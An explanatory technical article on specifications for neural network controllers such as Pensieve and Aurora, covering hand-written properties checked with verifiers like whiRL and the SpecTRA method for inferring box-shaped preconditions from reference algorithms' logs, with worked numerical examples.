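# Inferring pre- and postcondition specifications for neural controllers from trajectories

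## What a pre- and postcondition says about a controller

A neural controller is a trained neural network that reads the current state of a system and chooses the system's next action. Pensieve, which controls video streaming, is a typical example. A streaming service cuts each video into four-second chunks, and for each chunk Pensieve picks one of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). Its inputs include the download times of recent chunks and the buffer level, which is the number of seconds of video the viewer's device has downloaded but not yet played. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but makes the chunk larger, and playback stops if the buffer empties before the chunk arrives. Other neural controllers steer cars or set how fast a computer sends packets over a network.

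A trajectory is the record of one run, with the state and action at each step, and a log is a collection of trajectories. Logs are easy to collect, but engineers usually lack a precise, machine-checkable statement of how the controller behaves or ought to behave. The network's weights don't provide one, because nobody can read them as rules. Domain experts have traditionally written such statements by hand, and *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes that work as laborious, error-prone and confined to a few corner cases. The alternative is to infer the statements from logs.

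Write N for the network and x for its input, a list of m numbers. A specification pairs a precondition, pre, with a postcondition, post, and it holds when

> for all x: if pre(x), then post(N(x)).

The precondition is a condition on the inputs. The postcondition is the set or range of outputs allowed whenever the precondition holds. For a streaming controller, one specification might require a bitrate of 300 or 750 kbps when the buffer holds between 4 and 9 seconds of video. At a buffer level of 30 seconds, the precondition is false, so any output satisfies the specification. One specification therefore constrains only a small part of a controller's behaviour, so researchers infer them in sets. All specifications in a set must hold at once, so where two preconditions overlap, the output must satisfy both postconditions.

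This definition covers single decisions. But a controller works in a closed loop with its system, where each action changes the next input, and a requirement like "playback never stops" applies to the whole loop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats networks in feedback loops, with requirements on the states of the controlled system, as a separate class of verification problem.

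The if-then form is much older than neural controllers. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes, and he gave rules for proving such claims from the text of the program. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (1999), instead inferred likely conditions from program runs. Their tool, Daikon, recorded the values of variables while a program ran, tested a fixed list of candidate patterns against the record, and discarded each candidate as soon as a run violated it. On a short program that sums an array, Daikon recovered the textbook postcondition that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also reported that the array's length lies between 7 and 13, which was true only because all 100 test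 arrays had lengths in that range. With more varied arrays, it reported a length of zero or more. Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications* (2002), introduced the name "specification mining" and worked from the premise that "common behavior is often correct behavior". Their tool condensed the frequent sequences of calls to a programming interface into a small state machine, which a programmer could inspect and then use to look for bugs.

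### Why the precondition is usually a box

The usual precondition for a neural controller is a box, which gives one interval for each input: l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every i from 1 to m. With one input a box is an interval, and with two it is a rectangle.

People can read a box one line at a time, and an engineer who disagrees with it can point to the line they dispute. A table listing every input with its permitted outputs would be exact, but Chaudhary and colleagues note that it could need uncountably many entries. Boxes also suit verifiers, the programs that try to prove specifications. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses boxes because current verifiers process them efficiently and because they can still express many practical requirements, such as a limit on the size of a control signal. VNN-LIB, the standard text format for questions to a verifier, encodes a box directly. The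 sample query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives each input a lower and an upper bound, followed by a condition on the outputs, so a program that infers boxes can write them out in this format with hardly any translation.

The drawback of a box is that it bounds each variable separately. Playback stops when a chunk takes longer to arrive than the buffer lasts, so the dangerous states are those in which download time exceeds buffer level. On a chart of those two quantities, the border of the dangerous region is diagonal, but a box has only horizontal and vertical sides. An engineer can approximate the region with many small boxes, or use one large box that also includes harmless states.

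A box drawn around logged points also contains the space between them, including corners the system has never visited, and the postcondition applies there too. Chaudhary and colleagues call the resulting mistakes over-approximation errors and keep the total volume of their boxes small to limit these errors.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual competition, which recognise a proof that the specification holds, a counterexample that breaks it, or no answer, because the verifier ran out of time, failed or reported "unknown". A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a missing answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

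α,β-CROWN, the tool that took first place in 2026, uses bounds to cover every point in a box with a finite computation. It carries the input intervals forward through the network's layers to get limits on the outputs that hold for every input in the box. If those limits lie inside the postcondition, the proof is complete. If they are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting gives tighter limits but multiplies the work, and it takes up most of the running time.

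The query has to describe a counterexample, because VNN-LIB supports only questions of the form "does an input exist such that ...". Anyone who writes a "for all" statement must therefore negate it by hand, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts this as a defect of the format. An engineer who gets the negation wrong will receive a sound proof of a different statement. Suppose the streaming network scores each of the six bitrates and picks the one with the highest score. The query for the specification above is then whether a buffer level between 4 and 9 seconds exists at which one of the four higher bitrates scores at least as much as both 300 and 750. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the specification holds.

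Checking a specification against logged steps is a form of testing, and is much weaker than proving it. Hoare described how programmers test: they try a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work. Even if no logged step violates the specification, inputs between the logged ones still might. One advantage of a log over a proof attempt is that it contains states that occurred, in the proportions in which they occurred, whereas a verifier may return a counterexample that no viewer's device would ever produce.

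A proof may also not hold exactly for the deployed network. Roy and colleagues point out that solvers often treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, while the deployed network uses finite-precision arithmetic, so the two can differ slightly at the border of a postcondition. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for this reason in 2026. A counterexample must now meet the input conditions exactly. If its outputs meet the violating condition only to within 10⁻⁴, it still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

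### A log of eight steps

The following log is invented but uses Pensieve's bitrates. It includes only one input, the buffer level, to keep the arithmetic simple. In Pensieve, the buffer level ranges from 4 to 60 seconds.

| Step | Buffer level (s) | Chosen bitrate (kbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 300 |
| 2 | 7 | 750 |
| 3 | 6 | 300 |
| 4 | 9 | 750 |
| 5 | 12 | 1200 |
| 6 | 15 | 1850 |
| 7 | 18 | 2850 |
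| 8 | 21 | 4300 |

The loop is visible between steps 2 and 3, where the buffer shrinks by one second because a four-second chunk took five seconds to arrive. At step 3 the controller drops back to 300.

Now draw a box from 4 to 9 seconds. Steps 1 to 4 fall inside it, and the bitrates at those steps are 300 and 750. Read the postcondition off directly: the bitrate must be 300 or 750. Chaudhary and colleagues evaluate specification sets with two measures that they adapted from earlier work on specification mining and data mining:

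> support = logged steps inside at least one box ÷ all logged steps
>
> confidence = supported steps whose output satisfies every postcondition that applies ÷ supported steps

Here support is 4/8 = 0.5 and confidence is 4/4 = 1.

Confidence is perfect here because the postcondition lists every bitrate that occurred in the box, so no step of this log could have violated it. If we add a ninth step from another run, in which the buffer stood at 8 seconds and the controller chose 1850, support becomes 5/9 (about 0.56) and confidence falls to 4/5 = 0.8. Confidence is informative only when measured on steps that were not used to infer the specification. Even then, nine steps give less information than nine independent samples, because each step of a run depends on the one before. If the buffer level were the network's only input, a verifier given the same box could have found the violation at 8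 seconds without the ninth step, provided it finished in time.

What happens if the box grows? Going back to the original eight steps:

| Box (buffer level, s) | Steps inside | Allowed bitrates (kbps) | Bitrates ruled out | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 1, 3 | 300 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 9 | 1–4 | 300, 750 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 12 | 1–5 | 300, 750, 1200 | 3 | 0.625 |
| 4 to 18 | 1–7 | all except 4300 | 1 | 0.875 |
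| 4 to 21 | 1–8 | all six | 0 | 1 |

Confidence is 1 in every row. The last row has the highest possible score on both measures but is worthless, because a controller that picked bitrates at random would satisfy it. In general, a larger box can only add steps, and added steps can only add outputs to the list. Hoare's rules of consequence give the same asymmetry for proofs. Narrowing the precondition or weakening the postcondition of a proven claim needs no new proof, but widening the precondition or strengthening the postcondition does.

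So ranking specifications by support and confidence also requires measuring how much the postcondition rules out. Chaudhary and colleagues limit how many outputs a postcondition may allow. Jin and colleagues aim for tight output ranges as well as accuracy and coverage.

Several boxes do better than one. For example, one box can cover 4 to 6 seconds and allow only 300, a second can cover 7 to 9 seconds and allow only 750, and a third can cover 12 to 21 seconds and allow the four higher bitrates. All eight steps then have support, and every box still rules something out. But splitting further eventually gives eight boxes that each enclose a single logged step. That set scores perfectly on this log but would cover almost nothing in the next one. Inference methods differ largely in how they choose a box size between these extremes.

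### Describing a network and prescribing to it

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on who chose the bitrates, yet the meaning of the result depends on it entirely.

If all nine steps came from the network under study, the specification describes what this network does. The ninth step, with a bitrate of 1850 at a buffer level of 8 seconds, refutes that description, which we can correct by redrawing the box or allowing another bitrate. The log cannot show that the network did anything wrong. A description can still summarise a controller for its operators, or show that behaviour has changed after retraining.

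Suppose instead that the first eight steps came from an older, rule-based algorithm that engineers trust, and only the ninth came from the network. The same box and two bitrates now prescribe what the network should do, and the ninth step counts as evidence against the network.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that earlier researchers debugging Pensieve found that it systematically avoided two of its six bitrates, 1200 and 2850 kbps, and performed better once they restored them. Postconditions inferred from Pensieve's own logs would tend to omit both bitrates. Pensieve would then satisfy those postconditions with high confidence, and a longer log would only make the faulty behaviour look better established. Ammons and colleagues assume that common behaviour is often correct. That assumption is reasonable for a program that has passed its tests and misbehaves on some rarely used branch, but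 it is much less safe for a network, because training can produce the same mistake at thousands of steps, which makes the mistake common behaviour.

An inferred specification can show that a network is wrong only if it draws on something other than the network. One possible source is a reference algorithm, an older non-neural method for the same task, which Chaudhary and colleagues use in their system SpecTRA. They rightly offer the resulting specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, because engineers adopt a network for outperforming the old algorithm, and it can hardly do that while always agreeing with it. A counterexample to such a specification proves that the network departs from the behaviour inferred from the algorithm's logs, but deciding which of the two produced the bad action takes further judgement.

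Recorded outcomes are a firmer standard where they exist. AutoSpec learns from data that pair each input with the true answer. If a network predicts download speed, for example, the speed measured afterwards shows whether the prediction was right. A bitrate decision has no such answer, because the log contains only the controller's choice and what followed, not what would have happened under the other five choices.

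The remaining source is a safety requirement that people state in advance. It has more authority than any log, but someone must still translate it into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This can be hard for requirements such as Farrell and colleagues' examples, "avoid collisions with pedestrians" and letting people pass when it is culturally appropriate.

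## Specifications written by hand for network controllers

Experts wrote specifications for Pensieve by hand before anyone tried to infer them. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built a tool called whiRL and used it to check six handwritten properties, two for Pensieve and four for Aurora, a neural controller that sets how fast a computer sends packets over the internet. Later work on inferred specifications uses the same two controllers.

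### How Pensieve and Aurora work

Engineers train both networks by reinforcement learning. The network acts and receives a numerical reward, which doesn't indicate which action would have been right. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over time.

Pensieve receives the buffer level, the bitrate of the previous chunk, the measured throughputs and download times of the last several chunks, the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates, and the number of chunks left. Its reward rises with the bitrate and falls with start-up delay, playback interruptions and bitrate changes.

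Aurora does congestion control. Computers on the internet share links whose capacity they can't see. A sender that goes too fast fills the queues in the network, so packets arrive late or get lost, and a sender that goes too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora has to judge the state of the network from three statistics:

- The latency ratio is the current latency divided by the lowest latency observed so far. A value of 1 means that packets aren't waiting in queues.
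- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived. A value of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that half the packets disappeared.
- The latency gradient indicates whether latency is rising or falling.

Eliyahu and colleagues give the network these statistics for its ten most recent sending rates, which makes 30 inputs. A positive output raises the rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The reward combines throughput, latency and packet loss.

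Aurora has 48 neurons and Pensieve 384, so both are small enough for a verifier to handle. Engineers can also interpret their inputs. An engineer can easily say what counts as heavy packet loss, for example, but would find it hard to say what range one pixel of a camera image should lie in.

### The six whiRL properties

| Controller | Situation | Condition on the inputs | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
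| Aurora | Excellent network | All latency gradients from −0.01 to 0.01, all latency ratios from 1.00 to 1.01, all sending ratios equal to 1 | Eventually change the rate |
| Aurora | Excellent network | Same as above | Eventually raise the rate |
| Aurora | Heavy loss, low latency | Same latency ranges, all sending ratios at least 2 | Lower the rate at once |
| Aurora | Heavy loss, low latency | Same as above | Eventually lower the rate |
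| Pensieve | Fast downloads | Buffer of at least 4 seconds, past chunks each downloaded in under 4 seconds | Eventually avoid the lowest bitrate |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads | Buffer of exactly 4 seconds, past chunks each took over 4 seconds | Eventually choose the lowest bitrate |

Links with a shallow queue can have heavy loss and low latency at the same time, because the queue has little room for excess packets and the network drops them instead of delaying them.

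Only the property that requires an immediate reduction is a specification in the sense used so far. Its precondition is a box in 30 dimensions, and its postcondition is "the output is negative". The other five contain the word "eventually", and no single decision can violate them. Eliyahu and colleagues explain that for Pensieve, one chunk at low resolution on a good connection might not be a serious issue, but a controller that never moves to a higher resolution has failed. In verification, a requirement that something bad never happens is called a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens is called a liveness property.

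### How whiRL checks a whole run

To check an "eventually" property, a verifier needs a transition relation, which defines which inputs can follow which. A whiRL user supplies this relation along with the network. For Aurora, the relation shifts the history back by one place and adds a new entry. For Pensieve, it also requires the number of remaining chunks to fall by one and the "previous bitrate" input to equal the bitrate the network just chose.

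whiRL then places k copies of the network side by side, one for each step of the run, and ties their inputs together with the transition relation. The result is one network k times as large, and an ordinary verifier (here Marabou) can search it for a run of k steps that breaks the property. This technique is bounded model checking. It gets expensive quickly: in the worst case, the work for a network of n neurons grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

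A run of k steps is finite, so it can't by itself show that something never happens. whiRL therefore searches for loops. If a run returns to an earlier state without a good action in between, the system can repeat that loop forever. This doesn't work for Pensieve, because the number of remaining chunks falls at every step and no state can recur. For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues used a weaker property, "bounded liveness", which requires the good action to come within a fixed number of steps.

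When the real transitions are too complicated to write down exactly, the user writes a looser relation that includes all of them and some impossible ones. A proof is still valid because it covers every real run, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may include a transition that never happens in practice.

### Which properties held

On an excellent network, whiRL found no loop of up to ten steps in which Aurora keeps the same rate forever, but it found a two-step loop in which Aurora never raises the rate. Aurora keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum, and stays there even though the link is idle. Its three input statistics don't include the sending rate, so the inputs can repeat exactly while the rate keeps falling. This behaviour also satisfies "eventually change the rate", which suggests that the property is too weak to be very useful alone.

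Under heavy loss, Aurora doesn't always lower its rate at once. whiRL found an input with high and fluctuating loss for which the output is zero. For the "eventually" version, it found no violation up to eight steps, meaning no loop of that length or shorter in which Aurora never lowers its rate under heavy loss. Queries took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven and eight. At nine and ten steps, they reached the 24-hour limit. Whether the delay is a fault depends on whether the engineer meant that Aurora should lower its rate immediately or eventually.

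Pensieve failed the fast-download property at every length from two to eight steps. In the longest counterexample, a 36-second video, it fetched every chunk after the first at the lowest bitrate. whiRL found no violation of the slow-download property at the same lengths. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the reward, which penalises interruptions so heavily that Pensieve gains little by using spare bandwidth.

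The experiments during training fit that explanation. Aurora satisfied two of its four properties after the first of seven training episodes and never satisfied the other two. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. Marabou can't handle Aurora's original activation function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Pensieve normally outputs a probability for each bitrate, but they trained a variant that always takes the highest-scoring one. They say that readers should take the negative results "with a grain of salt", partly because some of the systems have manual rules that override the network. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing verification tool, reports a different result for the four Aurora properties and attributes the difference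 to an incorrect encoding in whiRL.

The positive results are also limited because "no violation up to eight steps" covers only 36 seconds of video, and most videos are longer. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) concede that the first version of whiRL could not prove properties of practical significance without very strong assumptions, such as that runs are very short. Their second version adds k-induction. For an "eventually" property, it searches for k consecutive steps without the good action, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, no run can go k steps without the good action, and the property is proven. If one exists but does not start from a possible initial state, the search is inconclusive and the user has to try a larger k. With this method they proved various properties that could not be proved before.

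### Where experts get their properties

Eliyahu and colleagues based the whiRL properties on extreme cases "where the desirable actions are clear" and wrote down the action for each. They did the same for DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. DeepRM should start no job when processors and memory are full, and should start a large job when the whole cluster is idle. Three of their four DeepRM properties failed on a single decision.

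Defining where an extreme case ends is much harder. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that constants such as the 1% margin on latency are "fairly ad hoc", and they suggest computing the ranges for which a property holds instead of guessing them.

The Pensieve property for fast downloads can forbid the right choice when download times are just under 4 seconds. Suppose that chunks at 300 kbps take 3.9 seconds each to arrive. The connection then carries about 308 kbps, and a chunk at the next bitrate, 750 kbps, would take almost ten seconds. With 4 seconds in the buffer, playback would stop. The controller should clearly stay at 300 kbps, but the property forbids this because each download takes less than 4 seconds. This problem doesn't explain the violations that Eliyahu and colleagues found, since they report that the inputs in their counterexamples showed room for higher bitrates. But a verifier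 could just as well return a counterexample in which the controller's choice is correct.

Another source of properties is a trend that should never reverse. Lin, He and colleagues, in *NN4SysBench*, a 2024 collection of networks and specifications for comparing verifiers, require that better download conditions never lead to a lower video resolution. They require the same of Aurora: when the network improves, the sender should increase its rate by the same amount or more. In general form,

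> for all inputs x and x′: if xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ for every i, then N(x) ≥ N(x′).

An expert can write a specification that compares two decisions without choosing a threshold for "good" or "bad". But no single logged step can violate such a specification, and a verifier built for one network needs a workaround to check it. *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SysBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2022) combines two copies of the network into a single network whose output is the difference between theirs.

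Lin and colleagues were less confident about the benchmark's specifications in 2024 than He and colleagues had been in 2022. The 2022 version covered only database tasks, and He and colleagues called specifications for systems "unambiguous" and straightforward to develop. The 2024 version also covered video streaming and congestion control. Lin and colleagues described its specifications as "subjective", with many of them "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey", and called the design of good specifications an open question.

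The added tasks explain much of this, I would think any reader of both papers will agree, because a database has right answers.

A learned index is a network that predicts where a database stores the record for a given key. The records are sorted, so every key has a true position, and a key that isn't in the database belongs between two that are. This gives the specification that, for any key between two neighbouring stored keys, the prediction must lie within a fixed error of their positions.

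Bitrates and sending rates have no ground-truth value, and experts disagree about what they should be. Under bad network conditions, Lin and colleagues require Aurora not to raise its sending rate, while Eliyahu and colleagues require Aurora to lower it. In whiRL's counterexample, Aurora keeps its rate unchanged, which satisfies Lin and colleagues' rule but violates Eliyahu and colleagues' rule.

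The difference matters more when the specification is used to train the network. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) trains a network and verifies it against a specification the user wrote. It labels each counterexample with the output the specification requires, adds it to the training data, and repeats the process until the verifier finds no more. For a learned index with 145,000 keys this took four hours, while a method that added a penalty to the training objective had not finished after 24 hours. The labels are easy to produce for an index, but a rule that only excludes the lowest bitrate leaves five possible labels. If a rule were mistaken, the network would be trained to follow it.

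Wei and colleagues drew three categories of specification from existing systems: bounds on the output for a range of inputs, monotonic trends, and bounds that need to hold only with a given probability. They admit that these categories are "not comprehensive". To check the probabilistic kind, their system Ouroboros repeatedly splits the input box and adds up the volume of the pieces it has proven safe. By default it treats all inputs as equally likely, which is rarely true in a running system, but users can supply another distribution.

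### A catalogue of eleven properties

Experts in physical processes can also draw on physics to write specifications. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) wrote eleven properties for controllers of hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over a series of passes. At each pass the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait, and how fast to roll. Their way of arriving at properties carries over to neural networks, but their proofs don't, because the controllers they audited are 174 short Python programs that a language model wrote.

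| Group | Properties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never roll below the target thickness; respect the mill's limit per pass; never remove a negative amount | Nobody can correct a slab that is too thin, and excessive force could damage equipment |
| Monotonic trends | Thicker slab, larger reduction; smaller grain, longer wait; higher force, lower speed | Grains in the steel grow during the wait, and a lower speed protects the mill from overload |
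| Responsiveness | Reduction varies with thickness; waiting time with temperature or grain size; speed with force or temperature | A controller that ignores the relevant input is degenerate |
| Consistency | Same input, same output; small changes in input cause no jumps | Operators need predictable and smooth operation |

Siboni and colleagues proved that the three safety properties hold for all 174 programs. But the program with the best score got stuck when they tested it on rolling a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm, a target outside the range their proofs covered. At a thickness of 5.400015 mm, the program narrowly missed the condition for its final pass and output a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the same output until the episode ended.

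No property in the catalogue forbids the controller from doing nothing, since a controller that does nothing never rolls a slab too thin. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more property would have flagged the fault: if at least 1 mm remains to be removed and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must remove at least 1 mm. Experts tend to think of such a property after they have seen the failure.

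### The case for and against writing by hand

The main advantage of a hand-written property is that it comes with a reason, which an engineer who doubts the property can dispute. When whiRL shows Aurora cutting its sending rate to a very low level on an idle link, engineers can recognize the fault without checking whether a log was representative or whether an older algorithm did the same.

A handwritten property can also cover states that no log contains. The learned-index specification applies to infinitely many keys that the database has never stored. Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora start from any input, since a sender should recover from any sudden change in the network. Logs are least useful for rare emergencies, where an expert's judgement is often clearest.

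Writing even six properties by hand takes real work. Each one needs an expert who understands the application and a translation into ranges, and properties of whole runs also need a transition relation. This work has to be repeated for each new application.

The translation is also easy to get wrong. He et al. explain that a database query covering more years must return at least as many rows. Their printed inequality is the wrong way round, although their worked encoding is correct. Siboni et al. found that their own check of the waiting-time trend had compared a fixed formula with itself, so it had "proved" the property for all 174 programs. After they corrected the check, the proof succeeded for only 98.

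The more serious weakness, raised by Chaudhary and colleagues, is that these properties specify little about ordinary operation. The whiRL ranges support this objection. If Aurora loses 5% of its packets while latency is 30% above the minimum, none of its four properties applies. If some of Pensieve's recent chunks took three seconds to download and others five, neither of its two properties applies. Even on a fast connection, the property that applies excludes only one of six bitrates.

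Experts leave these states out of their specifications because they don't know which bitrate is right. If 1200 and 1850 kbps are both defensible, an expert can't easily call either one wrong. The older streaming algorithms still have to choose a bitrate in those states, and their logs record the choices.

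## Turning logs of older algorithms into specifications

SpecTRA (Specifications from Trustworthy Reference Algorithms), published by Chaudhary and colleagues in December 2024, infers specifications for a neural controller from the logs of the algorithms it replaces. Experts designed these algorithms from their understanding of the task, and engineers have tested them in production for years, so their behaviour ought to be a usable proxy for correct behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues compare the older algorithms to human perception in image classification, where a person can judge whether the network has labelled a picture correctly. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Networking Systems*, a July 2025 workshop version by Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, narrows the claim from computer systems to networking systems but keeps the premise.

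SpecTRA uses two reference algorithms for each application. For video streaming, the buffer-based algorithm sets the bitrate from the buffer level, while model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the download speed and plans several chunks ahead. For congestion control, Cubic slows down when packets are lost, while BBR sets its sending rate from estimates of the link's capacity and shortest round-trip time.

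### Logs as the only input

An engineer who has a reference's source code could translate it into a logic solver's input language and work out the reference's output for every state. Chaudhary and colleagues consider this impractical in general, because a congestion control algorithm can have thousands of lines of intricate low-level code. Some earlier tools for inferring specifications of ordinary programs didn't need the source code, but they had to run the program on selected inputs. SpecTRA needs only a fixed set of logged states and actions, so it also works for references that are closed-source or require a lot of resources to run.

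The drawback is that SpecTRA can't fill gaps in the log. If no logged step has a buffer level of 13 seconds, SpecTRA can't determine what the reference would have done at that level.

Chaudhary and colleagues also argue that production logs show how the references behave in deployment. Their own experiments only partly have this advantage, because the researchers ran the two video algorithms in Pensieve's simulated training environment and took the congestion control logs from Pantheon, a research project that tests such algorithms.

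### What makes a set of specifications good

The formal definitions start from an ideal case in which the output of every reference is available for every input. Let R₁ to R_q be the references and Y the finite set of possible outputs. An input x has an interesting behaviour if the references' outputs, taken together, exclude at least one possible output:

> R₁(x) ∪ … ∪ R_q(x) ≠ Y

The union lets the network agree with any reference. If the buffer-based algorithm picks 300 kbps and MPC picks 750, both are allowed. A bad choice by one reference is therefore allowed, but the network doesn't have to copy it. Each added reference can only enlarge the unions, which leaves fewer interesting inputs, so Chaudhary and colleagues stop at two.

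For a single input, two references that each give one output can produce at most two of Pensieve's six bitrates, so the condition always holds. It can exclude something only when SpecTRA groups nearby inputs together.

Three measures describe a specification set:

> representation of a specification = interesting inputs inside its box ÷ all interesting inputs
>
> coverage of the set = interesting inputs inside at least one box ÷ all interesting inputs
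>
> volume of the set = the sum, over all boxes, of (u₁ − l₁) × … × (u_m − l_m)

Support counts all logged steps, while coverage counts only states in which the references ruled something out, so a set can have full coverage and still leave much of the log unconstrained.

The user chooses a threshold τ_cov for coverage, a threshold τ_rep for representation, and a cap τ_max on the number of outputs a postcondition may allow. The optimization problem is then:

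> minimize the volume of the set
>
> subject to: coverage of the set ≥ τ_cov,
>
> representation ≥ τ_rep for every specification in the set,
>
> number of allowed outputs ≤ τ_max for every specification in the set.

Minimizing volume alone would favour boxes that shrink to single points. The coverage and representation thresholds exclude that solution, and the cap excludes a huge box that allows every output. But the objective does not favour strict postconditions, so a set whose postconditions are all at the cap is as good as a stricter one with the same boxes.

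### From logged steps to boxes

Logs don't fit this problem directly, because two references will hardly ever have logged a decision at exactly the same input. SpecTRA therefore compares them over small regions, which this section calls cells. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into p equal parts. With m inputs, this gives pᵐ cells.
2. Keep only the cells that contain at least a set share of the logged steps of every reference.
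3. In each remaining cell, take the union of all outputs that the references chose there. Discard the cell if the union contains every possible output. The cells that are left are the interesting ones, and coverage and representation now count these cells instead of single inputs.
4. Go through the possible sets of outputs, starting with sets of one output and ending with sets of τ_max outputs. For each set, collect the interesting cells whose outputs all belong to it.
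5. Group the collected cells into clusters with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm.
6. Draw the tightest box around each cluster. The postcondition allows the outputs that the references chose in the cluster's cells.
7. Stop when coverage reaches τ_cov, or when no output sets are left.

DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A core point has at least that many points within the radius, counting itself. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of them, and the remaining points are outliers. SpecTRA uses DBSCAN to cluster cells. It sets the minimum to the number of cells that τ_rep requires, and the radius to the smallest one that could hold that many tightly packed cells.

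All cells have the same volume, so minimizing volume means including as few cells as possible in the boxes. Chaudhary and colleagues consider the search space too large for an exact solution, so they use clustering as an approximation. Clustering finds dense groups, and outliers don't stretch the boxes, but the result isn't guaranteed to be close to the optimum.

For Pensieve, the preconditions use four inputs (the buffer level and the last three download times), with p = 100, τ_rep = 0.01, τ_max = 5 and τ_cov = 1. Six bitrates and a cap of five per set give 62 output sets to go through. SpecTRA finishes in under 30 seconds.

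Chaudhary and colleagues chose the number of past steps, p, τ_rep and τ_max by trying several values and keeping those with high support and confidence on the references' training logs. Weak postconditions score higher on both measures, as we saw with the eight-step log in the first section, so it is unsurprising that the chosen cap is the loosest that still rules anything out. It allows five of six bitrates for video and two of three outputs for congestion control.

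### An example with sixteen cells

In this invented example, a controller chooses between 300, 750 and 1850 kbps. The preconditions have two inputs, the buffer level and the download time of the last chunk. A buffer-based reference picks 300 below 8 seconds of buffer, 750 from 8 to 14 seconds, and 1850 from 14 seconds up. The other reference is a planner that also uses download times. With p = 4 there are 16 cells, and each entry lists the bitrates that either reference chose in that cell.

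| Download time (s) | Buffer 4–8 s | Buffer 8–12 s | Buffer 12–16 s | Buffer 16–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 300, 750 | 750, 1850 | 1850 | 1850 |
| 2–4 | 300 | 750 | too few steps | 1850 |
| 4–6 | 300 | 300, 750 | 750, 1850 | 750, 1850 |
| 6–8 | 300 | 300, 750 | all three | too few steps |

Two cells are excluded for lack of data and one because the references chose every bitrate there, which leaves 13 interesting cells. Let τ_cov = 1, τ_rep = 0.2 and τ_max = 2. Each cluster then needs at least three cells, because τ_rep × 13 = 2.6. The DBSCAN radius is one cell width, so two cells are neighbours if they share a side.

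SpecTRA starts with single bitrates. The three cells with only 300 form a column, and box A fits them exactly. The one cell with only 750 is an outlier. The three cells with only 1850 form an L, so box B, the tightest box around them, also includes the missing corner. Coverage is now 6/13, or 0.46.

SpecTRA next considers pairs of bitrates. For 300 and 750, it collects every cell that contains no other bitrate, including cells with only one of the two. These seven cells form one cluster, and the box around them, C, contains eight cells. The pair 300 and 1850 only produces boxes A and B again. For 750 and 1850, seven cells form a winding chain, and the box around them, D, contains nine cells. Coverage reaches 1 and the algorithm stops.

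| Box | Buffer level (s) | Download time (s) | Allowed bitrates (kbps) | Cells in cluster | Cells in box | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4–8 | 2–8 | 300 | 3 | 3 | 0.23 |
| B | 12–20 | 0–4 | 1850 | 3 | 4 | 0.46 |
| C | 4–12 | 0–8 | 300, 750 | 7 | 8 | 0.85 |
| D | 8–20 | 0–6 | 750, 1850 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

All four specifications must hold at once. Boxes C and D overlap where the buffer is between 8 and 12 seconds and the download time is below 6 seconds. Each box's postcondition allows more than one bitrate, but 750 is the only one that both allow.

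### Where the errors enter

A cell's list of outputs contains only what the references did in the logs. In the example, the cell with a buffer of 12 to 16 seconds and a download time below 2 lists only 1850. Suppose that all the buffer-based algorithm's logged steps in this cell had a buffer above 14 seconds. The algorithm would pick 750 at 13 seconds, but no logged step shows this, so box B excludes it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this error and reduce it by requiring more observations per cell.

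SpecTRA dropped the cell at the missing corner of box B in step 2 because the cell didn't have enough data from both references, but the box still includes it and requires 1850 there. Perhaps the planner never visited the cell and the buffer-based algorithm chose 750 in it several times. Those steps would be in the log and would violate the specification.

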